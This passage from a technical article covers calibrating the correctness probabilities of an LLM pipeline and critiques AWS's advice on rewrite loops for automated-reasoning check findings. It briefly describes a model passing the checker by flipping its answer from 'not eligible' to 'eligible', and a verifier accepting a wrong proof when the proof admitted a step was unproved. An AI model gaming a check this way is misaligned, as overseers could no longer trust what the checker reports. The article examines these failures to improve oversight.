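Odds are the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. As before, r is the share of correct outputs that get the verdict, and f is the share of wrong outputs that do. Here r is 169/1,131 and f is 10/558, so an approval multiplies the odds by r/f, or about 8.3. If half of the outputs were correct, an approval would raise the odds from 1 to 8.3, which is a probability of 89%. If nine in ten were correct, it would raise them from 9 to 75, or 99%. Because f is based on only ten wrong approvals, random variation alone could put the 89% anywhere from about 82% to 95%.

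A developer can calibrate probabilities for a pipeline as follows:

1. Group past outputs by the fields of the record that affect reliability, such as the verdict, the reason for stopping, the agreement between translations and the type of claim.
2. Have people check a random sample from each group, including outputs that the pipeline blocked. Users never see those, so complaints won't reveal which of them were correct.
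3. Use the share of correct outputs in each sample as the probability, and report the sample size with it. If 74 of 100 are correct, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%.
4. Test the probabilities on new outputs, and repeat the exercise when the model, the checker or the policy changes.

Calibration alone doesn't make a probability informative. Suppose a pipeline's outputs fall into two equally large groups, one 90% correct and the other 50%. Giving every output 70% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which outputs to review. This shows up in the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and the score is 0.21 if every output gets 70% but 0.17 if each output gets its group's percentage.

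### How models and users act on "unknown"

A good record helps little if the message to the model or user drops its distinctions. In its integration guide, AWS recommends a rewriting loop for INVALID and SATISFIABLE findings. The sample prompt contains the finding, the premises, the claims and the contradicting rules, with an instruction to write a new answer consistent with the policy. This suits an INVALID answer, but a SATISFIABLE answer is already consistent with the policy, and its finding comes with no contradicting rules. At six months, the model could change "you are not eligible" to "you are eligible", and the checker would return SATISFIABLE again. AWS recommends stopping after two to five rounds and returning either the best answer with a warning or a default message.

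The prompt also lets the model explain what information is missing, which is the right response if the user hasn't stated their length of service. For SATISFIABLE findings, a separate prompt that includes both scenarios and doesn't ask for consistency would make that response more likely.

The guide's flow diagram has a similar problem with TOO_COMPLEX. It sends this finding to the rewriting step, although the finding contains no rules or scenarios for the model to use. It is better to follow the guide's table of actions, which recommends splitting the input or telling the user that the check could not verify the response.

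AWS's guide gives advice but no measurements of how models or users respond. The closest evidence comes from Dang and colleagues' test, where a verifier sometimes accepted a wrong Olympiad solution when the solution included an admission that a step was unproved, but never accepted it without the admission. Labelling a step "unproved" can therefore make a model more lenient as well as more cautious. But this evidence comes from a single solution, and the label was part of the solution rather than a checker's verdict.

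A direct test would be simple. Researchers could take correct outputs that a checker left undecided, and tell one group of models or users that the check "failed" and another that it "ran out of time before reaching a result". They could count how often each group abandons the correct answer. They would also need to include wrong outputs, because a message that led a group to keep every answer would get a perfect score if all the outputs were correct.
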